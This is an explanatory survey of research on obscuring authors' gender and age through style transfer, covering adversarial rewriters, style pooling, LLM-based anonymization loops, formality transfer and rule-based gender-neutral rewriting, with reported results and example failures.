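Shetty and colleagues tested the method on 19,320 blogs. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines how many of a group's writers it finds with how often it is right when it assigns a writer to that group. For gender, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.39, where random guessing would give 0.50. The rewrites scored 0.79 out of 1 on Meteor, an automatic measure of similarity to the original that allows for synonyms. Training against the classifier caused only part of the drop. A simpler program, trained only to reproduce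 sentences by the other gender, lowered the score to 0.61 with nearly the same similarity.

The more detailed tests measured how well the rewriter hid a blogger's age rather than gender. Ten classifiers that had not been used to train the rewriter scored 0.85 on average before rewriting and 0.53 afterwards, close to chance. Ordinary round-trip translation was much less effective. Shetty and colleagues tried four chains of languages in Google's translation service, and the best one lowered the classifier's score only from 0.90 to 0.81 on a sample of sentences.

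The best-known failures also come from the age tests. To make an adult sound like a teenager, the program replaced "my wife" with "my crush". To make a teenager sound like an adult, it changed an interesting day "at skool" to an interesting day "at wedding". It also turned "i do believe all you need is love" into "i dont think all you need is love", reversing the meaning. Shetty and colleagues see no obvious way to hide an author's age group while keeping a word like "wife". More general wording, such as "someone I love", would sometimes hide it, but the combined loss doesn't specifically favour general wording over swapping in a word with a different meaning.

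### Uncertain instead of wrong

As with word replacement, pushing a classifier's accuracy well below chance has a drawback, because a suspicious reader can reverse its answers. Emmery, Manjavacas and Chrupała (2018) argued in *Style Obfuscation by Invariance* that aiming for wrong answers also damages meaning, because it encourages swaps such as "wife" for "husband". They proposed aiming for chance-level accuracy instead, with text that carries no sign of either group.

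Their method works on the encoder's numerical summary of the sentence. A decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from this summary, while a small classifier tries to guess its style from the same numbers. Training normally nudges every setting of a network in the direction that reduces the error. With gradient reversal, the classifier's own settings change in the normal direction, but the nudge changes sign when it passes back into the encoder. For the encoder's settings $\theta$ and a step size $\eta$, the update is

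$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}}}{\partial \theta} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The minus sign inside the brackets is the reversal. It trains the encoder to keep information that helps rebuild the sentence and drop information that helps guess the style.

Emmery and colleagues tested this on five English versions of the Bible and left gender to future work. A classifier identified which version an original verse came from 86.6% of the time, against 20% by chance. Gradient reversal alone reduced this only to about 71%. Adding a decoder that receives a label for the desired style reduced it to 38%, and adding random noise to the summary reduced it to about 25%. A program that needs a style label is still partly doing transfer.

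The Bible versions have matching verses, so Emmery and colleagues could also train an ordinary translation model on real pairs. This model reduced the classifier's accuracy to 8%, well below chance. Yet four raters gave its output 1.88 out of 3 for meaning, compared with 2.12 for the version with gradient reversal and a style label. That suggests that missing pairs are not the only obstacle to preserving meaning, although the raters saw just 20 verses per program, and the program they preferred had also changed less. The preferred program still made mistakes, such as turning a young ox that "will take his rest" into an ox that "shall take his work". With noise added, its score for meaning fell to 1.35 and the verse contained "an ox - goat" that takes "his horses".

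### When the safest sentence is an empty one

Xu and colleagues applied the same aim to gender, using round-trip translation through French. Their loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuild}} + \alpha R$$

where $R$ measures how much the rewrite gives away and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. In the adversarial version, $R$ is the negative of a gender classifier's loss, and gradient reversal carries it back into the translator. This is the kind of adversarial round-trip translation that Faustini and colleagues later compared with IDT.

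The second version has no classifier. Xu and colleagues first trained one translator on each group's sentences and froze both. They then penalised the main translator for differing from them:

$$R = \max_{a} \sum_i \Big| \log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}, a) \Big|$$

Here $X$ is the original sentence, $y_i$ is the $i$-th word of the rewrite, $y_{<i}$ stands for the words before it, and $a$ is the group. The penalty is low if a translator trained only on men's sentences and one trained only on women's both give each word about the same probability as the main translator does. Xu and colleagues call this penalty a fairness risk.

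The table shows their results on 4,000 Yelp sentences. GLEU scores, which go up to 100, measure how many short word sequences the rewrite shares with the original.

| Text | Gender classifier's accuracy | GLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | – |
| Plain round-trip translation | 72.5% | 45.1 |
| Fairness risk, $\alpha = 1$ | 71.8% | 44.2 |
| Fairness risk, $\alpha = 100$ | 70.7% | 40.9 |
| Adversarial, $\alpha = 1$ | 72.5% | 44.1 |
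| Adversarial, $\alpha = 5$ | 66.8% | 23.0 |

Plain translation accounts for about three quarters of the fairness-risk version's success in hiding gender, even at that version's strongest setting. The adversarial version hid more, but it changed the sentences so much that half of their overlap with the originals disappeared. Even then, the classifier did about as well as human annotators did on unaltered text, where they guessed the author's gender correctly for 66% of a sample of sentences. The annotators struggled with sentences like "the food is delicious", which the classifier often got right.

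On a second collection, Facebook comments labelled by political party, the strongest adversarial setting reduced the classifier's accuracy to exactly 50% by producing an empty sentence for every test comment. This is an extreme case of mode collapse, in which a program produces the same one or few outputs whatever the input, because they defeat the classifier. Empty text contains no information about its author, so this was the best result in the study by the privacy measures alone.

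### Masking words and refilling the gaps

Tokpo and Calders (2022), in *Text Style Transfer for Bias Mitigation using Masked Language Modeling*, limited the damage by leaving most of the sentence alone. Their program combines word replacement with an encoder's summary of the whole sentence:

1. A classifier labels the sentence, and an explanation method called LIME estimates how much each word contributed to the label. The program masks the words that contributed most.
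2. A language model uses the remaining words to work out what might fit each gap.
3. A separate encoder reads the original, unmasked sentence and produces a summary of its content. Its training rewards it for staying close to an ordinary summary of the sentence and for leaving a classifier no sign of the original style.
4. The program averages the summary with its representation of each gap, then chooses a word.

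The program needs a summary of the original because the surrounding words often aren't enough to choose the right replacement. If "mothers" is removed from "The event was kid-friendly for all the mothers working in the company", a program given only the remaining words might fill the gap with "children". A summary of the original should steer it towards "parents".

In the first of two tasks, Tokpo and Calders tried to neutralise online comments that human raters had marked as biased for or against a gender. A classifier labelled 88% of the results neutral, and the text was far more fluent than the output of five competing programs. The program changed "I hope the man learned his lesson" to "I hope the driver learned his lesson", which removes "man" but leaves "his".

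The second task, making women's Yelp sentences read as if men had written them, was much harder. Tokpo and Calders' program raised the share that a classifier labelled as men's from 18% to 43%. Prabhumoye and colleagues' program reached 69% on the same test but scored lowest of all on preserving content. Tokpo and Calders suggest that this task was harder because gender-biased comments contain recognisable words, while an author's gender is a much vaguer target. Their program still relied on familiar cues such as a partner's gender, changing "I had prosecco and my boyfriend ordered a beer" to "i had prosecco and my wife ordered a beer".

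Tokpo and Calders also tested the program without the summary. The share of sentences that passed as male rose to 84%, but in a longer version of the paper, they explain that in most cases the program had learned to replace every female-sounding word with "pistol". One of the stripped-down versions turned a remark about not buying extra insurance into "i did not buy the pistol !" Their automatic measure still gave the version without the summary 96.6% for preserving content, compared with 99.1% for the full program. When rewriting the comments without the summary, the program changed a complaint about articles "disparaging women as idiots" into one about articles disparaging Muslims.

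### Pooling the styles of several groups

In *Style Pooling*, Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) moved every group's text towards a common style instead of towards another group's. Their blog experiments hid bloggers' ages, so the results show what the method can do but not how well it would hide gender.

The model treats each real sentence as if someone had first written it in a common style and a group's habits had then altered it. Training searches for a common version from which the program can rebuild the original, and which is also probable under a pooled language model. To build the pooled model, Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick train one language model per group and combine them in one of two ways. For $M$ groups with language models $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the intersection averages the probabilities of the whole sentence $y$:

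$$p_{\text{inter}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j(y)$$

The union takes the lowest probability that any group's model gives to each word $y_t$:

$$p_{\text{union}}(y) \propto \prod_{t} \min_{j}\, p_j(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The intersection is meant to keep only what the groups share, and the union to mix in habits from all of them. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick say they found by experiment that the union adds features from every group, though its formula looks odd for that purpose because it penalises any word that even one group avoids.

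They checked this with artificial styles, dividing Yelp sentences at random into three groups and misspelling five different common words in each. The intersection corrected 99.2% of the misspellings. The union left 54% of them in place and introduced misspellings from other groups in 46% of the places where it could. The split is probably near even because each spelling is very improbable under at least one group's model, so the minimum gives neither spelling much of an advantage.

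The intersection has an optional extra, which they call de-boosting. It gives each word a score based on its relative frequency $f$ in each group,

$$s_w = \frac{\max_j f_{w,j} - \min_j f_{w,j}}{\max_j f_{w,j}}$$

and makes high-scoring words less likely in the output. A word that teenagers use three times as often as adults scores 0.67, and one that both use equally scores 0.

On the blogs, a classifier correctly told teenagers from adults 64.7% of the time before rewriting and 60.9% after the intersection with moderate de-boosting. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the share of sentences classified with more than 75% confidence fell from 14.2% to 4.8%. Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that the remaining accuracy came from what people wrote about, which a change of style does not hide.

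The fairness test used a second classifier, which predicted whether a blogger was a student or worked in the arts. In its training data, 80% of the students were teenagers and 80% of the arts workers were adults, so it could use signs of age as a shortcut. The true positive rate gap is the share of teenage students it recognised minus the share of adult students it recognised.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Gap |
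|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.6% | 0.35 |
| Rewritten with A4NT | 54.7% | 0.21 |
| Intersection, no de-boosting | 65.3% | 0.35 |
| Intersection, moderate de-boosting | 65.1% | 0.18 |
| Union | 65.4% | 0.36 |

De-boosting nearly halved the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, while A4NT reduced the classifier's accuracy to little better than guessing. De-boosting helped more when the training data were more skewed. With a 95:5 split, it reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.23. With a 65:35 split, it reduced the gap only from 0.12 to 0.11, while A4NT reduced it to 0.05.

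### Whose style counts as neutral?

Mireshghallah and Berg-Kirkpatrick warn that a "central" style may be the majority's. A program could hide differences by rewriting everyone's text in the dominant style of its training data, which would erase how marginalised communities write. They say finding a neutral style that avoids this needs further study.

Their test with misspellings shows how this could happen. Each misspelling belonged to one group, while the other two groups used the standard form. The intersection removed the minority form almost every time, which they describe as majority voting. The program would treat a word or spelling from a minority dialect the same way.

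The concern is most concrete in a test they share with Xu and colleagues, which uses tweets labelled as African-American English or standard American English. The intersection with de-boosting lowered a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 86.3% to 62.1%. A program can achieve that by making the first group's tweets more standard, the second group's less standard, or both, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. If the program mostly makes the African-American English tweets more standard, the burden of protecting privacy falls on the people whose dialect it removes.

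The union partly addresses this objection because it lets minority features survive and spread, but this gentler option did nothing for fairness in the occupation test. A collection with equal amounts of text by men and women has no gender majority to impose its style, though it can still contain minorities within each gender. It also matters who makes the choice. A blogger who gives up her slang to stay anonymous has decided that anonymity is worth the loss, but an applicant has made no such decision when an employer standardises every cover letter.

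### Guess, rewrite, guess again

Large language models can rephrase a sentence on request, so there is no need to train a special rewriter. However, they do not reliably identify which words reveal information about the author. Wang and colleagues had participants try to block a model's guesses about a writer. They also asked ChatGPT to rewrite the same kind of texts, and it succeeded for 50% of them. They found that a rewrite works only if it changes the part that made the guess possible. In one text that revealed the writer's education, removing "MBA" blocked the guess, but a participant who removed "career-wise" and kept "MBA" did not block it.

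Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, turned this into a procedure. One language model guesses the author's attributes and explains its reasoning. A second model reads the guesses and rewrites the passages behind them. The first model then guesses again from the new text alone. With $t_i$ for the text in round $i$ and $A_i$ for the guesses,

$$A_i = M_{\text{guess}}(t_i), \qquad t_{i+1} = M_{\text{rewrite}}(t_i, A_i)$$

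The loop stops when the first model can no longer infer any of the chosen attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds. In an example about the author's sex, the first round removed direct references and the second dealt with subtler phrasing. After that, the model could not infer the author's sex with any certainty.

*AgentStealth* (2025) uses a similar loop. In one example, the original text mentions "travelling with my husband", and the first rewrite changes this to "a partner". The guessing model still infers the author's marital status, so the rewriter tries again instead of stopping after one replacement.

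Staab and colleagues tested 13 models on online comments. Three rounds lowered the accuracy of the guesses from 66.3% to 45.3% across all attributes, which included sex, age, location and occupation. In a study with 50 people, participants consistently preferred the language models' versions to those of conventional anonymisation tools, which black out names and numbers. However, the loop still often fails, since about 45% of the guesses remain correct. Its stopping rule also depends on the guessing model, so a text that passes may still reveal its author's attributes to a better model.

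In December 2025, *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) described this loop as the prevailing approach to anonymising text, and newer work mostly refines it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses the loop to find the revealing passages, then generates several replacements for only those passages, so the rest of the text isn't needlessly reworded. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to guess, rewrite and judge its own rewrites, then improves its rewriting through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

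The loop mainly targets what people reveal through content. Staab and colleagues excluded methods that only change style, arguing that guesses from style alone can be unreliable and need special training data. *I Am No One* (2026) changes style to hide who wrote a text, rather than the writer's gender. A small language model builds a profile of an author's writing habits from five samples and uses it to guide the paraphrase. In a test on texts by known authors, this lowered the F1 score of a program that identifies the author from 66 to 26 out of 100, while ordinary paraphrasing lowered it to 53.

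That result may not carry over to gender. Shetty and colleagues point out that hiding an author's identity doesn't necessarily hide their age or gender, because choosing between two genders is generally easier than picking one author out of many.

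## What does formality transfer add, and how is formality tied to gender?

Formality transfer rewrites casual text as formal text, or the reverse. It has a large supply of parallel data, which gender transfer mostly lacks, because most people can make a sentence more formal on request but few would know how to rewrite it "as a man". It matters for gender because many of the informal habits it removes, such as stretched vowels and rows of exclamation marks, are also gender cues.

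### A hundred thousand pairs

Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, built the standard collection for formality transfer, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus (GYAFC). They started with sentences from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer forum, and removed questions, sentences with web links, and sentences shorter than 5 or longer than 25 words. They used a classifier to pick out the informal sentences, then sampled about 53,000 from each of the two most informal sections, Entertainment & Music and Family & Relationships.

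Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote one formal version of each sentence. Four experts reviewed the results, explained their rejections and blocked workers who kept doing badly. Together, 85 of the most reliable workers wrote four versions of each sentence set aside for tuning and testing. The collection has about 110,000 sentence pairs.

Five people then rated each of 500 test sentences per section. They scored formality from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), fluency from 1 to 5, and similarity of meaning from 1 (completely dissimilar) to 6 (completely equivalent). These are the average scores for Entertainment & Music:

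| Text | Formality | Fluency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.23 | 3.90 | – |
| Human rewrite | 0.38 | 4.45 | 4.57 |
| Hand-written rules | −0.59 | 4.00 | 4.85 |
| Phrase-based translation program | −0.19 | 3.96 | 4.64 |
| Basic neural translation program | 0.05 | 4.05 | 3.55 |

The rules keep the meaning best because they change the least. They fix capitals, expand contractions, replace slang and cut repeated letters. The basic neural program produced the most formal text of any program in the table, but its meaning score is closer to "share some details" than to "mostly equivalent". So parallel data doesn't remove the trade-off between changing the style and keeping the meaning.

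### One sentence made formal

Rao and Tetreault found paraphrases in 47% of a sample of the human rewrites, changes to capitals in 46%, changes to punctuation in 40% and deleted fillers in 26%. One worker turned "he iss wayyyy hottt" into "He is very attractive."

Some of these changes also remove gender cues. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2012), in *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media*, compared the vocabulary of 14,464 Twitter users whose gender they had inferred from first names. Lengthened words, exclamation marks, emoticons, "omg" and "lol" were typical of women, and swear words, "nah", "ain't" and "bruh" were typical of men.

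Take the invented sentence "omg my hubby looooves this show!!!!", which a careful worker might rewrite as "My husband enjoys this programme very much."

| Informal | Formal | What happens to the gender cue |
|---|---|---|
| "omg" | deleted | Typical of women, now gone |
| "my" | "My" | Typical of women, still there |
| "hubby" | "husband" | Both typical of women, still there |
| "looooves" | "enjoys ... very much" | The spelling and the word "love" are both typical of women, now gone |
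| "show" | "programme" | No obvious cue |
| "!!!!" | "." | Typical of women, now gone |

The rewrite removes most of the stylistic cues but keeps the strongest cue, the mention of the husband. Formalising a man's "nah bruh that game was damn good" would remove "nah", "bruh" and "damn" but keep the mention of the game. Formalising should therefore make men's and women's texts more similar in style while changing their content little.

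Human readers notice some of the same cues. According to Nautilus' *Your Exclamation Points Speak Volumes!* (2025), *Nice to meet you.(!) Gendered norms in punctuation usage*, by Yin, Appel and Wakslak, found in experiments that people more often assumed a message full of exclamation marks came from a woman. They also saw the sender as warmer but less analytical and less powerful, whatever the sender's gender.

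### Is formal writing male?

If formal writing sounded male, formalising everybody's text would make everybody sound like a man. Some evidence links formal language with men. Bamman and colleagues cite earlier studies that describe men's style as more formal and explicit. *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (2019) found that translation programs used male terms more often for formal Korean sentences, though it suggests that the gender balance of occupations may partly explain this.

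The link between formality and gender is weaker than it looks. Bamman and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which Herring and Paolillo found the usual differences between male and female bloggers in word classes such as pronouns and prepositions. The differences disappeared when they compared blogs of the same kind. Women wrote more diaries, men wrote more blogs that commented on links, and each kind had its own style.

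Bamman and colleagues grouped their Twitter users by vocabulary, without using gender. In one group, which was 90% women and seems to have been older than average, 75.6 of every 100 words were standard dictionary words, compared with 74.9 for men overall. In a mostly male group whose tweets had features of African-American English, the figure was only 69.0. A formality program would probably change the second group's tweets more than the first's, which again raises the problem of treating a dominant style as neutral.

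A model can still learn a link between gender and formality that exists only in its training data. Suppose women wrote 80% of a collection's informal sentences and 20% of its formal ones, and that women write "husband" three times as often as men. The word would be nearly twice as common in the informal half (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, against 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4). A classifier trained on this collection would treat "husband" as a sign of informality, even though the word itself isn't informal. A rewriter trained to satisfy that classifier would be rewarded for removing the word when making text formal.

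GYAFC's pairs prevent much of this. A worker who formalises a sentence about a husband normally keeps the word "husband", so it is about equally common on both sides and doesn't indicate formality. The pairs don't help with "omg" or "!!!!", which are both informal and gendered. GYAFC doesn't label its writers' gender, so nobody can tell from the corpus how many of its informal sentences women wrote.

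### Changing gender and formality together

Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*, tried to change formality and gender at once, as a woman might want if she wished her reviews to sound male and formal. They used the GYAFC dataset for formality and Reddy and Knight's Yelp reviews for gender, with about 2.9 million sentences from each gender.

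In these reviews, a formality classifier rated women's and men's test sentences almost equally informal (0.833 and 0.831 on a 0-to-1 scale), so informality does not indicate gender. But it labelled 88.1% of the gender training sentences as informal. This creates a different confound, because a program that learns "male" from these sentences also learns "informal".

Prabhumoye and colleagues' program targets only gender, but when it made women's sentences sound more male, their average formality score fell from 0.167 to 0.102. Kang and Hovy (2019), in *Style is NOT a single variable*, call this style drift, where changing one style may change others because styles occur together in real text. In their analysis of a million tweets, for example, formal writing was associated with signs of a master's degree and informal writing with signs of a high-school education.

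Dabas and colleagues first tried running a gender rewriter and a formality rewriter one after the other, but the second step often undid or swamped the first. Their own program adapts Prabhumoye and colleagues' translation through French. It has a single decoder, which gets feedback from two classifiers at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{decoder}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gender}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{formality}}$$

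The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each style counts. The program duplicates sentences from the rarer formality class to balance the training data. The loss uses only GYAFC's formal and informal labels, not its pairs, so it lacks the protection that the pairs provide.

| Women's sentences | Male score | Formal score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.242 | 0.167 | – |
| Prabhumoye and colleagues' program (gender only) | 0.502 | 0.102 | 0.908 |
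| Two basic rewriters in sequence | 0.448 | 0.357 | 0.937 |
| Dabas and colleagues' program | 0.751 | 0.241 | 0.866 |

Their program changed the apparent gender far more than the others did, but the text was still mostly informal. The formality scores are also uncertain, because the classifier that produced them was trained on Yahoo Answers, not restaurant reviews. Kang and Hovy's formality classifier scored 89.9 out of 100 on GYAFC but only 35.0 on a harder test, a mixed set of texts that raters could also label "neutral".

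The content scores are misleading. They compare the average word vector of each sentence with that of its rewrite, and the highest score in the table went to the two rewriters used in sequence, which turned a remark about gorgeous surroundings into one ending "in your daily ring while a cat". Dabas and colleagues' own program rewrote "the people are always super friendly" as "the food is also very good". Such output may hide the author's gender, but mainly because so little of the original text is left.

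Fifteen readers, eight men and seven women, also judged the rewrites. Eleven said the new program's sentences best combined maleness and formality, and nine found them the most formal. Eleven were satisfied with the new program's rewrites, but all 15 thought another program, a basic gender rewriter, had kept the content best.

Eleven out of 15 is 73%, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. This sample was far from random, because the readers were all humanities graduates or graduate-level students who had worked on raising awareness of gender bias. Dabas and colleagues also report that 65% of readers "felt better" after reading the new version, which is impossible with 15 people (nine would be 60% and ten would be 67%). The study suggests that readers could tell the programs apart, but it can't show that rewriting makes people judge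 a review more fairly, because the readers never made judgments whose fairness could be measured.

### Adjusting each style separately

*StyleRemix* (Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues, 2024) treats formality as one of seven adjustable features. The others are length, grade level (how much schooling a reader needs), sarcasm, active or passive voice, use of function words such as "if" and "would", and type of writing, such as narrative or persuasive.

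To get parallel data, Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite 1,500 paragraphs in 16 ways, such as "more formal" and "less formal". On a scale from 0 to 1, a classifier gave the originals an average formality of 0.68, the more formal versions 0.97 and the less formal ones 0.43. They used each set of rewrites to train an adapter, a small add-on that steers a language model in one direction.

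The program scores an author on all seven features and compares the scores with the average of $m$ authors:

$$d_i = x_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} x_j$$

It picks the features on which author $i$ is most unusual and applies the adapters that push the text towards the average, more strongly for more unusual features. This made a chatty blogger's text more formal. "I was surprised, but not complaining lol" was replaced by a passage that began "Initially, I experienced a notable degree of surprise". It also made a passage from a speech by Barack Obama less formal, and added an "Oh".

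On blogs, one version of StyleRemix cut the accuracy of an author-identification program by 41% of its original value. Language models that Fisher and colleagues simply told to rewrite the text cut it by 18% to 28%, but kept somewhat more of the content. On scholarly paragraphs, where writers' styles are probably more alike, no version of StyleRemix cut accuracy by more than 12%.

This design handles the confound between formality and gender well, because a user can see which feature changed and leave formality alone. One could adapt it to gender by replacing the average author's scores with the midpoint between men's and women's scores. But Fisher and colleagues tested only whether it hides a writer's identity, not whether it hides their gender.

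### How formal is formal?

*Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) questions whether GYAFC teaches formality at all. It defines formal text strictly, by features such as hedging, passives and nouns in place of verbs. A classifier trained on older data labelled 91.1% of GYAFC's formal sentences as formal, but when GPT-4o applied the strict definition to 1,000 of them, only 98 passed. The definition is demanding ("Blue is my favorite color" may fail it), but Rao and Tetreault's raters had also scored the human rewrites at only 0.38, barely above neutral, so most of the rewrites are tidied-up casual English.

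Yu and colleagues therefore built a smaller collection. They used GPT-4o to pick out 1,500 casual sentences from GYAFC and write an informal and a formal version of each, which people then checked and revised. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had an F1 score of 0.06 on formal rewrites after training on GYAFC and 0.88 after training on the new collection. It also reached 0.83 with strict rewrites that skipped the casual step, so most of the gain seems to come from the stricter examples. Research that still uses GYAFC to judge formality is lenient in the same way. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), for instance, measures success with a classifier trained on GYAFC.

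A stricter formal style should remove more gender cues, including the personal pronouns that women on Twitter use more than men, but it also loses more meaning. One model turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which no longer addresses anyone. Yu and colleagues found that formalising with GPT-4o noticeably changed the sentiment of 14% to 24.5% of texts, depending on the kind of text, usually by softening it. Women on Twitter also use more emotion words, so softening these may hide a woman's gender by making her sound less pleased or angry than she was.

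### Formality and gender bias

The closest evidence on language models comes from more general rewriting. *Secret Keepers* (2024) tested whether classifiers could still predict authors' traits after a language model had reworded their texts. Only 31% of the gender classifiers became less accurate. Asking the model to correct syntax and grammar preserved more cues than asking it to rephrase. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested several prompts, including one to make texts more formal. Rewriting reduced the variation in how complex people's writing was by 21% to 50% and amplified patterns associated with dominant groups. So formalising probably weakens gender cues but is unlikely to remove them.

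None of these studies formalised a classifier's training data and then measured the true positive rate gap, so the effect of formality transfer on biased decisions is untested. Formality transfer might help with reviews and social media posts, where informal style varies a lot, but it would probably do little for professional biographies, most of which are fairly formal already.

Formality can also differ with the gender of the person described. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) studies reference letters written by language models, and counts it as bias if letters for men contain a significantly larger share of formal sentences than letters for women. Making every letter equally formal would remove that difference, but the letters could still describe men and women differently. In the paper's example, ChatGPT called Kelly a "well-liked member"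 of her academic community and Joseph a "natural leader", and both phrases are formal.

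## How are gendered pronouns and nouns rewritten in neutral terms?

Explicit gender cues are the easiest for a program to find. English has relatively few of them: some pronouns, such as "she", some job titles, such as "fireman", and words such as "mother". A short list of rules can therefore neutralise most of them in English, but not in languages such as German, French or Arabic.

### "She", "her" and "fireman"

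In *They, Them, Theirs*, Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) built a program that makes a sentence gender-neutral in three steps. An invented example is the sentence "She keeps her helmet by the door because she is a fireman, and the job suits her."

1. The program replaces words that always have the same neutral form. Both uses of "she" become "they", and "fireman" becomes "firefighter".
2. "They keeps" is ungrammatical, so a parser, which works out the structure of a sentence, finds the verbs whose subject was "she". The program changes "keeps" to "keep" and "is" to "are". It leaves "suits" alone, because the subject of that verb is "the job".
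3. "Her helmet" needs "their", but "suits her" needs "them". The program writes out every combination (four in this case) and keeps the one that GPT-2, an early language model, finds most natural.

The measure of naturalness in the third step is perplexity. For a sentence $x$ of $n$ words, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Perplexity is low if the model gives each word $x_i$ a high probability given the words before it. "Keep them helmet" and "the job suits their" should both have high perplexity, so the result is "They keep their helmet by the door because they are a firefighter, and the job suits them."

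*NeuTral Rewriter* (Vanmassenhove, Emmery and Shterionov, 2021) used a similar design with different tools. Its program uses the grammar of the sentence to choose between "their" and "them", and a grammar checker to correct the verbs. The program had trouble with "he's", which can mean "he is" or "he has", and turned "He's worked" into "They are worked".

The word lists are also incomplete. *Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) prints a list that combines those of both programs. It covers job titles, "mankind" and feminine forms such as "waitress", but has no entry for "mother" or "husband". A program that relied on it would turn "She is a devoted mother" into "They are a devoted mother". The list also replaces "man and wife" with "husband and wife", which is still gendered.

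### Rules that write their own training data

Both groups used their rules to make parallel data, in which each original sentence is paired with its neutral version. Sun and colleagues filtered 100 million Wikipedia sentences down to 15 million that contained pronouns of only one gender, ran the rules on them, and trained a translation-style neural model on the resulting pairs. They also added gender-swapped copies with the same neutral target, and included sentences that needed no change so that the model would learn when to leave text alone. Vanmassenhove and colleagues did much the same with 2.26 million sentences from Reddit.

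A trained model is simpler to run than a chain of parsers and checkers, and it may also cope with sentences that the rules get wrong. To compare the two, both groups used the word error rate, which counts the words one would have to substitute ($S$), delete ($D$) or insert ($I$) to turn the output into a correct version of $N$ words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Seven of the 17 words in the firefighter sentence differ from the original, so leaving the original unchanged would give an error rate of 41%. Changing everything except the verb "keeps" would give 6%.

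| Test set | Unchanged | Rules | Neural model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: 500 sentences from tweets, Reddit, news, film quotes and jokes | 12.40% | 0.63% | 0.99% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 3,167 artificial sentences (WinoBias+) | 8.76% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 500 film and TV subtitles | 14.09% | 0.45% | 0.18% |
| Vanmassenhove and colleagues: 500 Reddit sentences | 11.02% | 0.52% | 0.02% |

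These figures are all very low. The two groups disagree about whether the neural model beats the rules that generated its training data, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Nearly half of the mistakes by Sun and colleagues' model involved emojis, spaces and rare symbols, which seldom appeared in its Wikipedia training data. Vanmassenhove and colleagues trained their model on Reddit, where these are common.

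A model trained on the output of a rule-based system can be more accurate than the rules if their mistakes are scattered and their correct outputs are consistent. Sun and colleagues' rules turned "She sings in the shower and dances in the dark" into "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark" because the parser had misparsed "dances". The model correctly wrote "dance" because its training data included enough correct examples.

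General-purpose language models did worse at first. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, wrote "Does they come" and used "themselves" where "them" was correct. It made fewer of these errors when the prompt included examples. *GATE X-E* (2024) found that most of its remaining failures were unrelated edits or incorrect answers that the sentence needed no rewriting. Current models are far stronger and are unlikely to make basic grammatical errors in English.

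### When almost every word has a gender

In Italian, "All the senators have been informed" is "Tutti i senatori sono stati informati", where the words for "all", "the", "senators", "been" and "informed" are all masculine. *Gender-Neutral Rewriting in Italian* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) gives the neutral version "Ogni membro del Senato ha ricevuto l'informazione", or "Every member of the Senate has received the information". This version changes the subject, the verb and the construction, so replacing words from a list could not produce it.

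A masculine generic is a masculine form that is supposed to cover a mixed group. English guidelines often recommend replacing "actress" with "actor", which looks similar but causes little trouble because "actor" no longer clearly means a man. In Italian, French and German, however, the rewriter has to remove the masculine form.

These languages also give a gender to nouns for objects, and a program must leave those nouns alone. The German word "Leiter" can mean a leader or a ladder, and only the first meaning needs neutral wording. Amrhein and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to apply the English method to Spanish, which produced a model that did not distinguish people from things.

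### Starting from the neutral half

Amrhein and colleagues avoided most of these rules by reversing the direction. Sun and colleagues start from real gendered text $S$ and use rules to produce an artificial neutral version, $T_{\text{pseudo}}$. Amrhein and colleagues start from neutral text $T$ that people really wrote, and produce an artificial gendered version, $S_{\text{pseudo}}$. With $\theta$ for the model's settings, training changes from

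$$\max_\theta\; p(T_{\text{pseudo}} \mid S, \theta) \qquad \text{to} \qquad \max_\theta\; p(T \mid S_{\text{pseudo}}, \theta)$$

A model learns to write like the target text, so mistakes there do more harm than mistakes in the input. In the reversed version, people wrote the target text. Reversing also avoids confusing the two meanings of the German word "Leiter", "leader" and "ladder", since someone who wrote "Leiter*in" must have meant a person.

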